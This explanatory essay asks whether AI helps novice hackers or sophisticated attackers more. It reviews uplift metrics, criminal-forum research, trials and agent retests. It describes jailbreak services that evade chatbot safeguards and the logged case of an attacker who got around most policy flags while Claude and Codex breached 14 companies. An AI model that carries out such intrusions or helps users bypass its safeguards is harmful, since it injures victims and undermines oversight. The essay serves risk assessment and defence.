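# Whether AI helps novice hackers or sophisticated attackers more

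## What uplift means and how to compare attackers

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, spy on or disable someone else's computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps people carry out these attacks by writing deceptive emails, explaining unfamiliar software and producing code. The newest AI systems do much of the hacking themselves. Researchers and governments disagree about who gains most from this help.

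One view is that AI most helps people with little or no training, who could not have attacked anyone before. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, argues that anyone who can install an AI coding agent can now complete hacking tasks that untrained people could not complete a year earlier. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and carries out many steps itself, whereas a chatbot only gives advice.) The other view is that AI most helps groups that already have skill, staff and money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2025 that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use models that anyone can buy or download.

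Both statements could be true, because the RAND claim is about what a beginner can now do and the NCSC's is about who can do the most. Much of the argument involves claims like these that are about different things, so the terms need careful definition.

### Attacks and attackers

In a typical break-in, the attacker first researches which software the target runs, who works there, and what is worth stealing. The attacker then gets in, often by deceiving an employee, for instance with a phishing email that asks for a password. Some attackers exploit a flaw in the target's software instead. Once inside one machine, the attacker moves through the network to the important machines and copies the data out. Ransomware gangs also lock the victim's files and demand payment.

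In most attacks, each stage depends on the ones before it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance at each. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time, or about 6% if AI makes one stage certain. But if the attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance at one stage, the overall chance can't exceed one in a thousand, however much AI helps with the other four.

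*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls a stage like that a bottleneck. It describes how much time, labour and specialist knowledge an attacker needs for each stage, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. AI makes the biggest difference where it reduces the time, labour or knowledge needed to get through a bottleneck.

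Language models have written fluent phishing emails for years. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a surge in reported phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found none. Their best guess was that writing the email had never been the hard part, since a phishing operation also needs infrastructure and expertise, but they allowed that criminals might be slow to adopt the technology. Their evidence also predates agents that can handle the later stages of an operation.

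*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, sorts attackers into three classes and rates how much AI would help each class at each stage of an attack. The lowest class is novices: opportunistic criminals, less-skilled hackers for hire, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. The middle class includes organised criminal groups, along with capable states and the companies that sell hacking tools to those states. The highest class is the most capable states, which have plenty of money and staff skilled in both AI and hacking. In this dispute, "sophisticated attackers" usually means state groups and established criminal groups with skilled staff, money and their own tools, all of which fall into the upper two classes.

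*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides attackers more finely, into five levels that run from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Labels do not match well across documents. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its warning threshold at AI that would help a "moderately skilled actor", meaning someone with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking. That person is much more skilled than a complete beginner but much less capable than a ransomware gang, so a finding about "less-skilled" attackers may concern either a computing graduate or someone who has never opened a command line.

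### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve with the other tools available, which is the baseline. Most of the difficulty in measuring uplift comes from the baseline.

Novices can get a lot of help without AI. Search engines and tutorials are free. Ready-made attack scripts have circulated for decades, and people who run them without understanding them have long been mocked as "script kiddies". Criminals also sell stolen passwords, rent out malicious software, and hire themselves out. If the first page of search results explains an attack as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

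Sophisticated attackers start from a much higher baseline, with experienced colleagues and their own tools. The same chatbot answer may save them ten minutes or no time.

AI companies do not agree on the baseline either. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording companies use to decide when a model has become dangerous. Google DeepMind's rule for cyberattacks compares the attacker with one working without generative AI. OpenAI's rules for cyberattacks specify no baseline, although its rule for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021. The framework aimed at the moderately skilled actor counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If that phrase includes last year's free AI models, each new model is compared with its predecessor and may show little uplift, even while the total effect of AI keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but does not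 reflect current conditions.

The word "uplift" also has several meanings. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a RAND paper applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Security Institute uses it only for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, with no human involved. Under the guidelines, researchers should specify whom they studied, what outcome they measured and what the comparison group had. Two uplift figures reported without those details may measure entirely different things.

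Crime services further complicate the comparison because they connect the classes of attacker. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense (2026)* forecasts that few small criminals will become advanced hackers, and that many will instead use AI-enhanced services that produce phishing kits or adapt published attack code for them. The NCSC similarly expected in 2024 that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. When a novice attacks with a rented tool that a skilled gang built using AI, both get uplift. Someone counting attacks would credit it to the novice, while someone tracking the proceeds might well credit it to the gang.

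### New abilities and faster work

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets attackers do something they couldn't do before, from throughput uplift, which lets them do what they already could, but faster, more cheaply or against more targets. The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, pointed mostly to throughput uplift, because AI had sped up or scaled existing methods of attack more than it had created new ones.

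Novices and professionals can each gain capability or throughput from AI. A petty fraudster who already sends phishing emails gains throughput when AI writes them in ten languages. A criminal gang that has always bought its attack code gains a capability when AI lets it find software flaws itself. Murray and colleagues add the category of target uplift, for attackers who move up to larger and better-defended victims. An experienced gang can gain this kind of uplift as easily as a beginner can.

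Capability uplift may increase an attacker's ability without increasing their skill, a distinction that Bruce Schneier, a security writer, draws in his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. He argues that for most of history the two went together, because only someone who understood how to do a thing could do it, and that computers separated them. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in half an hour, and any such feat would have relied on their own expertise. Script kiddies had some of that ability with almost no skill. Schneier says AI is widening the gap fast, because models can increasingly attack by themselves with very little direction.

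A novice may complete an AI-assisted attack without learning anything, so a test of the novice's knowledge would show no uplift. Schneier still sees a role for skill, writing that today's systems all do better in the hands of skilled attackers.

His larger worry is that people who get dangerous abilities without long training may never learn the restraint that doctors and engineers acquire as part of their professional training. He argues by analogy and gives no figures, but if he is right, AI increases the number of people willing to attack as well as the number able to.

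More script kiddies can mean more successful attacks, because they can target different networks and many organisations are slow to fix known flaws. One reader commented on the essay that even a vast increase would change nothing, since a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all. That holds for a single well-kept network, where ten thousand people running the same agent are in effect one attacker trying repeatedly.

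### Four meanings of "benefits most"

Even with the baseline settled, "who benefits most?" can mean at least four things: who gets the largest relative increase in their chance of success (such as becoming ten times as likely to succeed), who gets the largest absolute increase in percentage points, who carries out the most additional successful attacks, or who causes the most additional damage.

A short formula ties these together:

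extra harm = N × (a₁·p₁·d₁ − a₀·p₀·d₀)

N is the number of attackers in a group, a is the number of attempts each one makes in a given period, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the damage per success. The subscript 0 marks the value without AI and 1 the value with it. Murray et al. and Anterola et al. base their estimates on more elaborate versions of the same idea. N also includes people who turn to crime for the first time because of AI, with a₀ equal to zero.

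The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the measures come apart. Each attacker makes one attempt, with or without AI.

| | 10,000 novices | 100 sophisticated attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% | 40% |
| Chance of success with AI | 1% | 60% |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Relative gain | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| Absolute gain | 0.9 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
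| Extra successful attacks | 90 | 20 |
| Extra damage | $0.9 million | $100 million |

In this table, novices have the larger relative gain and more extra successes, while sophisticated attackers have the larger percentage-point gain and more than a hundred times the damage. Two analysts who agree on every figure could still reach opposite conclusions about which group AI helps more, depending on the measure they choose.

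The result also depends on how many attempts each attacker makes. If AI saves the sophisticated attackers enough labour that each makes ten attempts instead of one, their successes rise from 40 to 600. They then lead the novices on extra successes too, by 560 to 90. This is throughput uplift, and a study that measured only the chance of success per attempt would miss it.

Changes among novices can matter just as much. Novices would match the original $100 million in extra damage if there were about 1.1 million of them, or if AI let the same 10,000 reach victims who lose about $1 million each time. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether novices with AI keep hitting small targets or start hitting large ones.

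Published estimates do not settle the question. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would cause about $68 billion a year in extra harm. They attributed some 73% of that harm to the two lowest of their five tiers of attacker, through phishing, email fraud and off-the-shelf malware, which is the reverse of the invented example. But they based the estimate on their own assumptions, and they say that the dominance of the low tiers is a modelling choice.

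Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of late-2025 AI in nine attack scenarios and found that it did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. The largest relative increase in expected damage was in phishing by amateurs. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell, partly on the reasoning that AI tools would hinder the attackers. Most of these figures came from a language model playing the part of cybersecurity experts. In the one scenario where nine human experts also gave estimates, they expected far larger increases than the model did, so the figures deserve little weight.

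Better inputs have to come from different sources. A controlled trial can measure p, or the time an attempt takes, by giving AI to some participants and withholding it from others. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results both in percentage points and as multiples of speed. No trial can show how many people will decide to attack, how often, or whom they will target, because those quantities depend on what real criminals do. A rise in recorded attacks is also ambiguous, since it may only mean that defenders have become better at spotting them.

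## What criminal forums show about adoption

Criminal forums are one of the few places where outsiders can watch criminals decide whether to use AI. Some are ordinary websites, and others require anonymity software such as Tor. Members sell stolen passwords and malware, ask for help and argue. Many forums let anyone register, so beginners join in large numbers and researchers can read the posts.

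People who doubt that AI has helped novices much cite these forums as evidence. They argue that if AI had turned novices into capable attackers, successful beginners would brag on the forums, post instructions and sell what they had built. Researchers have found little of this, they say, so the gain to novices has been small. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether such a change would be visible on the forums and on what researchers have found there.

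### WormGPT and FraudGPT

Much of the early alarm came from two products, one of which was WormGPT. In March 2023 a programmer announced on Hack Forums, an English-language site popular with script kiddies, that he was building the chatbot. According to *Hype vs. Reality*, by Sancho and Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro, he promised privacy and no censorship, and launched it in June at €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. He told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had trained GPT-J 6B, an older open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

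WormGPT closed on August 8, 2023, and its developer blamed the media attention. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study of four forums published that November by the security firm Sophos, includes his closing statement. He conceded that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that AI companies build into their models. Some forum users called the project a scam.

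There was less evidence that FraudGPT was a real product. In late July 2023, a seller on a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel began offering it for $90 a month, alongside DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. The seller claimed more than 3,000 successful users for these AI services, but all the advertisements disappeared within weeks. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no proof that any of the four products worked. They also doubted that one seller could have built four models at once, since even a dedicated team would need months to build one. They guessed that the products were wrappers that added a jailbreak to the customer's question and sent it to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through a stolen account.

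Evil-GPT cost $10 and seemed to need a key from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which suggested that it was another wrapper. XXXGPT was advertised as having no restrictions, for $90 a month, but one forum user who tried the demo found that it refused to write malware.

A wrapper can do no more than the model underneath it, so these products gave beginners little they could not already get. At most, they saved customers from having to find a jailbreak and open an anonymous account. Their sales do show that some people wanted the help enough to pay for it.

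### From slow adoption to an established trade

Trend Micro reported on the subject repeatedly, and its conclusion changed. In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that AI had not disrupted the criminal underground as it had other industries. Malware writers used ChatGPT much as other programmers did. But they also wrote that the bar to becoming a cybercriminal had been "tremendously lowered", because people could now create malware without knowing how to code. Their examples were more modest, such as a bot for inflating SoundCloud play counts that its seller said ChatGPT had written almost entirely.

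By spring 2024 criminals seemed to have given up training their own models. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* described a new trade in "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which the seller provides an anonymous connection to a mainstream chatbot and keeps the jailbreak up to date. It listed FraudGPT as possibly a scam. It said criminals were slow to adopt AI because they want an easy life, switch tools only when the new one pays better than the old, and avoid big changes that might get them caught. That May, SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reported the researchers' view that criminal adoption was lagging "way, way behind industry" and that criminals probably didn't need AI.

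A few weeks later, TrendAI's *Surging Hype* reported more products on sale, including three versions of one called WormGPT. Demand was growing "slowly but steadily", though the researchers still had not seen a real criminal model.

The fourth and latest report, from January 2026, reads quite differently from the earlier ones. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a move "from experimentation to industrialization" and say that the barrier to entry "has collapsed". A few lasting sellers had replaced the new brands that used to appear every week. One of them, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for what it called an uncensored model running on its own machines. The researchers examined it and found evidence that it was sending requests to mainstream models from companies such as Google.

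So the trade had become established while the product stayed much the same. Steady sales are not evidence of who the customers are or whether their attacks succeed. The best evidence that the barrier to entry has collapsed comes from deepfakes, where free apps turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Breaking into a company's network is much harder, and Ciancaglini and Sancho themselves expected only "incremental" change in 2026.

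On two of the four criminal forums it examined in 2023, Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies. Novice hackers ("script kiddies") were keen to generate malware but often couldn't get past the chatbot's refusals or understand the errors in the code they got. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported that a handful of toolkits for spam and mass mailing now included AI, but found no evidence of criminals using AI to develop new malware or exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

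### The CrimeBB study

A later academic study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), examined far more material. It used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. The researchers searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began after November 1, 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The last thread was from December 10, 2025.

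Two researchers closely read about 3,200 of these discussions for recurring themes, and one of them also went through more than 20,000 others. The sample included 300 discussions drawn at random across forums and dates, and another 300 drawn across topics after software had grouped the threads by subject. A language model picked the other 2,600 or so when asked to find discussions of "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it.

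About a fifth of the threads the language model picked had nothing to do with the subject. It also labelled threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but these labels were wrong so often that the researchers ignored them. The findings therefore rest on the judgement of two readers, with few hard counts to support it. Still, about four-fifths of the sampled threads were picked for being about AI coding, so the readers had a good chance of seeing any success stories beginners posted.

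They saw very few. Most of the people who found AI useful for coding could already program, and many were describing how they used it in their day jobs or hobbies. They used chatbots instead of searching the web for error messages or consulting cheat sheets, though checking the chatbot's code took up some of the time saved. Several warned beginners against using it, and one wrote that without some grasp of programming, "you won't know what part of the code broke". When people posted their attempts to make crime tools with AI, more experienced members often mocked them.

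Novices mostly used ready-made scripts, which they could buy cheaply or get free once the scripts had become less effective. A chatbot that produces faulty code adds little to what those scripts already offer. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of excitement about WormGPT and similar products, but it was largely requests for free access and speculation about the future. They found no significant evidence of novices using such products to learn hacking or build working tools. They also think that the idea of a chatbot as a hacking tutor does not account for why people join forums, since new members want company and a sense of belonging as much as instruction.

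Safeguards seemed to hinder forum members. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many moved to open-weight models, whose jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model, but these were slower, generally much less capable, and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues call this compelling evidence that safeguards add friction for novices, but accept that they cannot stop a determined attacker. The lasting jailbreak services that Trend Micro found are consistent with this, because people pay for a jailbreak only when they can't easily get one themselves, though these services also let novices pay to get past the safeguards.

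AI had changed some kinds of crime, mostly those that already depended on volume. People used it to fill junk websites with text that would rank well in search results and earn advertising money, to run social media bots, and to keep up romance scams with more victims at once. They often earned little, sometimes a few hundred dollars a week, and the work still took a lot of human editing. This is mostly throughput uplift, and AI also offset some of it, as romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of to them. The researchers found almost no sign of AI agents at work across the rest of cybercrime, including ransomware and the management of hijacked computers, and they advised policymakers not to panic.

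*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) also found little discussion of AI. It covered 373,024 posts and comments, up to January 2026, from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large forum on the Tor network. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The community on bank fraud had three mentions, and the one on money laundering had five. WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar names came up 109 times. The monthly rate of AI mentions had risen about twentyfold since ChatGPT's release, from almost nothing. These counts come from a keyword search, which misses people who use AI without mentioning it.

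### Would the forums show it?

Forum discussions may understate how much criminals use AI, because a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to hide it from rivals and the police. Hughes and colleagues reply that members also have reasons to talk. AI is a fashionable subject, sellers want something new to advertise, and anyone who could show beginners a reliable way to gain skill would win a lot of respect. Where AI did work, as with junk websites, members discussed it at length. If it had worked for hacking too, the researchers would expect at least a trade in tools and guides.

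This is a good answer for methods that people can package and sell, but a weaker one for a beginner who subscribes to a mainstream AI agent and has nothing to sell. For example, when forum members in the study asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no forum market developed. Discussion can also decline because a method works. Threads about mass-producing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues suggest may reflect successful adoption. They saw no similar burst of shared success in hacking, which favours their view, but a lack of discussion is still hard to interpret.

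Some novices may never visit a forum, particularly if a chatbot answers their questions. *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026) reports that criminals are increasingly turning to Telegram. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that forums may be losing importance, but they still expect any real breakthrough on Telegram or Discord to spread back to the forums.

Open forums also cover only part of the comparison between novices and sophisticated attackers, because state hackers and invitation-only criminal groups do not discuss their work there. The "skilled" users in the CrimeBB study are forum members who can program, and they are far less capable than an intelligence agency. The study can therefore support the claim that novices gained little, but it can't show that sophisticated attackers gained more.

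The CrimeBB threads stop in December 2025, before the agent-driven attacks of autumn 2026, and the researchers said that a major innovation might break through in 2026. The forums have changed since. Sophos' 2026 study *AI in the underground* describes AI as a prominent topic and reports a rise since January in advertisements for specialists who can put AI to criminal use. Criminals would probably not recruit such people if the tools needed no skill. In June, Palmer's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (2026) reported that many members remained sceptical and some feared for their livelihoods. That same month, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) described AI as a "productivity layer" for routine criminal work and found less enthusiasm for fully autonomous hacking than expected.

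By October, an autonomous hacking tool that ran on stolen AI access was for sale on criminal forums, according to research by the security firm Bitsight covered in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). Discussion of AI agents had risen by 67%. In November, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study that found criminals using agents in their attack campaigns. Hughes and colleagues had treated the absence of a market for such tools as evidence that little had changed, so the sale of one should count against extending their conclusion to late 2026. It does not show whether the buyers are novices.

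Almost all of this newer evidence comes from companies that sell protection against cyberattacks and gain when customers are worried. Gibson (2026), in *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream*, cites a count by one such company, Flashpoint, of more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, relays another firm's account of a surge in such tools on the dark web. Reports like these are weak evidence of how many attacks succeeded. The early reports from Trend Micro and Sophos are more believable because both companies played down a threat they could have used to sell products. The academics have no products to sell, though Hughes and colleagues openly criticize AI hype and may have leanings of their own.

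Even if the forums gave a complete picture, low adoption would not prove that AI has little potential to help attackers. Trend Micro attributed the slow start to criminals already having methods that worked, and that reason could have applied even if a much better AI model had been available. Forums provide some evidence of how many people attack and how often they try, but much less of how likely a novice is to succeed with a current agent.

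## Whether AI can replace the skill a novice lacks

In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security argues that AI helps experienced criminals but helps novices more, because they start from nothing.

A chatbot can make up for a beginner's lack of skill only if the beginner can use its answers. Someone with no background can't easily tell a wrong instruction from a right one, or work out why a script has failed, and beginners on criminal forums often got stuck on such problems. Advice may therefore be worth more to people who already know a fair amount. An agent avoids much of this problem because it runs the script itself, reads the error and tries again, so results for chatbots may not apply to agents.

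### Advice from a chatbot

The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024), an early analysis, split the question by phase of attack and type of attacker. Controlled trials came later, including one that Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026.

Researchers recruited 157 people, some novices and others "technical" participants, a few of whom had a background in security. Half could consult leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges formed three chains of steps, each resembling a complete attack.

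Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

Both results look like skill-levelling, where a tool helps weak performers more than strong ones and so narrows the gap. But most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, so chance could plausibly explain them. The trial was small for this purpose. If the two skill tiers were the same size, each of the four groups had about 39 people. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them is about 20 points either way. The margin on the difference between 18 and 5 is even wider.

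The trial's speed figures cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder chains, so those results can't show which group AI helped more. The technical participants may have had less room to improve on the easiest chain, if many could already do it. The trial also had no experts, so it can't show how much the same chatbots would have helped a ransomware gang or an intelligence agency.

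Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough basic skill and motivation to keep going rather than helping equally at every step. This kind of help brings more people to the difficult stages but doesn't get them through. It could still increase the number of people who take up hacking.

Two other sources are consistent with this. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows a student who was new to hacking through almost a year of practice challenges with an AI tool. The tool helped her most by giving her an overview and a structure at the start. She was also one of the two researchers, and she was not a complete beginner, since she had about six years of experience running computer systems. In CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, the organisers of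 a hacking competition report rising participation in categories where novices had rarely succeeded, and they consider AI the most plausible main cause.

Safeguards slowed RAND's participants down. The model refused at least one request from half of those with AI, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. Someone using an equally capable model without safeguards would have lost less time, so the trial may understate how much such a model could help a novice.

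A smaller experiment found clearer gains on simpler tasks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt. Participants who had code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A task-by-task comparison also found a gain, but it was not statistically significant. Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that could be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

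The experiment measured progress through separate short tasks, while RAND's measured whether people could complete a whole chain. Both findings could be right if chatbots help novices get a little further but seldom to the end.

### Work done by an agent

In June 2026 RAND published a retest of the same challenges. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two of the company's publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and supervised the agent only lightly, mainly to deal with programs that had frozen.

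A few months earlier, people who had eight hours and a chatbot almost always failed the harder versions of these tasks. RAND's first trial in effect measured how much a beginner could learn from a chatbot in a day. With an agent, the beginner mostly needs to know how to install it and describe a goal. If a novice and a computing graduate type the same simple request and get the same result, their difference in skill no longer matters for that task.

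In the retest, however, RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves instead of giving it to novices, some of whom might have given up during installation or when a program first froze. (Sperisen and colleagues expect that obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can explain how to install an agent.) The models were also newer than those in the trial, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them act. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which made its task easier. RAND treats this case as a warning to organisations that clean up only partly after a break-in.

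Sperisen and colleagues concluded that unskilled people could probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". When asked, Claude Code can write and run the kind of attack script that novices used to get from others.

A practice system is easier to break into than a real one because its designers have made sure that there is a way in, and nobody is watching for intruders. An agent can fail many times and still succeed. On a well-run network those failures set off alarms, and the defenders can cut the intruder off. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that common AI attack tools are still "relatively blunt" and produce bursts of unusual activity. A skilled operator might notice that an agent was making too much noise and rein it in, but a novice probably wouldn't. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active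 defenders, who may use AI themselves, although the results would then depend on how good those defenders were.

The AI Security Institute tests models on longer exercises called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to cross from first access to final goal. Opus 4.6, which had done so well in RAND's retest, completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps in a small, weakly defended range called The Last Ones. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish that range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts.

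By December that range was far too easy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated company network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

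| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

These prices weaken the objection that novices can't afford the computing power for advanced attacks, but the test conditions matter more. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a novice using the public version would have to get past. Getting access to the strongest models is another obstacle. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

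No human helped the models, so the result does not depend on anyone's hacking skill. This is good evidence that such a model could do most of a novice's work on a network like this one. But a state group running the same model would also get 12 out of 12, plus whatever its own staff could add. A test without human attackers can't show whether the novice or the state group would gain more.

### Low-skilled attackers in practice

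Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an early case in which a seller in Britain used Claude to build ransomware. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and charged $400 for the ransomware program, $800 for a kit with a control panel for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool for hiding malicious programs from security software.

Anthropic judged the seller's skill from the conversations with Claude. The seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix complicated faults without help, and the company concluded that AI had removed the need for years of training. This inference is reasonable but not secure, because capable programmers also let AI write code they could have written themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied heavily on Claude but showed strong knowledge of how Windows works.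 Relying on AI is therefore weak evidence of incompetence unless the person also asks questions that only a beginner would ask.

Anthropic did not show that the ransomware hurt anyone. It called the malware capable and the marketing successful, but it named no victims and gave no sales figures. The case is evidence that someone with apparently little skill could make ransomware good enough to advertise.

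Anthropic's report also covers North Korea, which has long placed IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for its weapons programmes. These workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the regime could send. Anthropic found operators who held engineering jobs but apparently could not write basic code or a professional email without Claude. This is employment fraud, not hacking, but if Anthropic is right, AI gave beginners an ability they lacked, and a government earned money from their work.

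Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes the best-documented low-skilled intruder so far, investigated by a group of malware researchers called OALABS. The attacker had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex onto someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to the researchers. They recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's instructions and the agents' reasoning.

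The logs record break-ins at at least 14 companies. The attacker often typed requests as vague as "recon this", and Claude looked for exposed systems, found weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. He also asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained his full name, and later revealed his home internet address. Across all sessions, Claude flagged only nine policy violations and Codex one, and the attacker got around most of these flags. OALABS doubts that the AI companies can simply tighten their rules, because legitimate security testers make very similar requests.

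This is much stronger evidence than the ransomware case, since it includes real victims and a full record of who did what. He was not a complete novice, though. The folder held several other stolen copies of Claude, so he seems to have repeatedly hijacked other people's agents. The logs also contain no proof that he made money from the stolen data. According to an editor's note in OALABS' *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the models were at least a generation old, and less restricted models could probably do the same.

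Researchers could study this attacker because he was careless. Careful attackers seldom leave their logs on a stranger's server, so cases found this way will tend to feature beginners. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* also relies on AI logs that hackers exposed by accident, but it covers a broader group. The Talos researchers found a "wide disparity in sophistication" that depended on how much the users knew. Hackers of every skill level were getting help, mostly from closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). So knowledge still mattered, even if agents had made it possible to do some damage without much of it.

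### More easy targets than attackers

How much damage a novice can do with AI depends partly on how many systems are badly protected. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, discusses research by the consultancy NorForge on criminals using Cairn, a free program that has AI models pursue whatever goal the user types in. The researchers could read instructions such as "fetch credit cards" because the criminals had left their control panels open to the internet. Instructions this simple were sometimes enough for Cairn to steal card details and cryptocurrency by exploiting basic mistakes, such as systems that didn't ask for a password.

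The model failed about 90% of the time, but attempts cost an average of $4.17 each, or roughly $50 per successful break-in, so an attacker can afford many failures. A capable hacker could have done the same work for less, because the novices were paying the model to work everything out from scratch.

Sanabria, who advises companies on security, thinks ordinary firms have been safe mainly because there were too few criminals to attack them all. His example is the 2016 theft of data from the taxi company Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to test a list of leaked passwords, and more than 100,000 of them worked. The pair picked Uber because it was the best-known company on the list, and they had time to use only one other login before their arrest.

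If targets are that plentiful, new attackers mostly add victims instead of competing for the same ones. Sanabria also expects novices to be more chaotic than professionals, because they may attack at random without knowing or caring what they could break.

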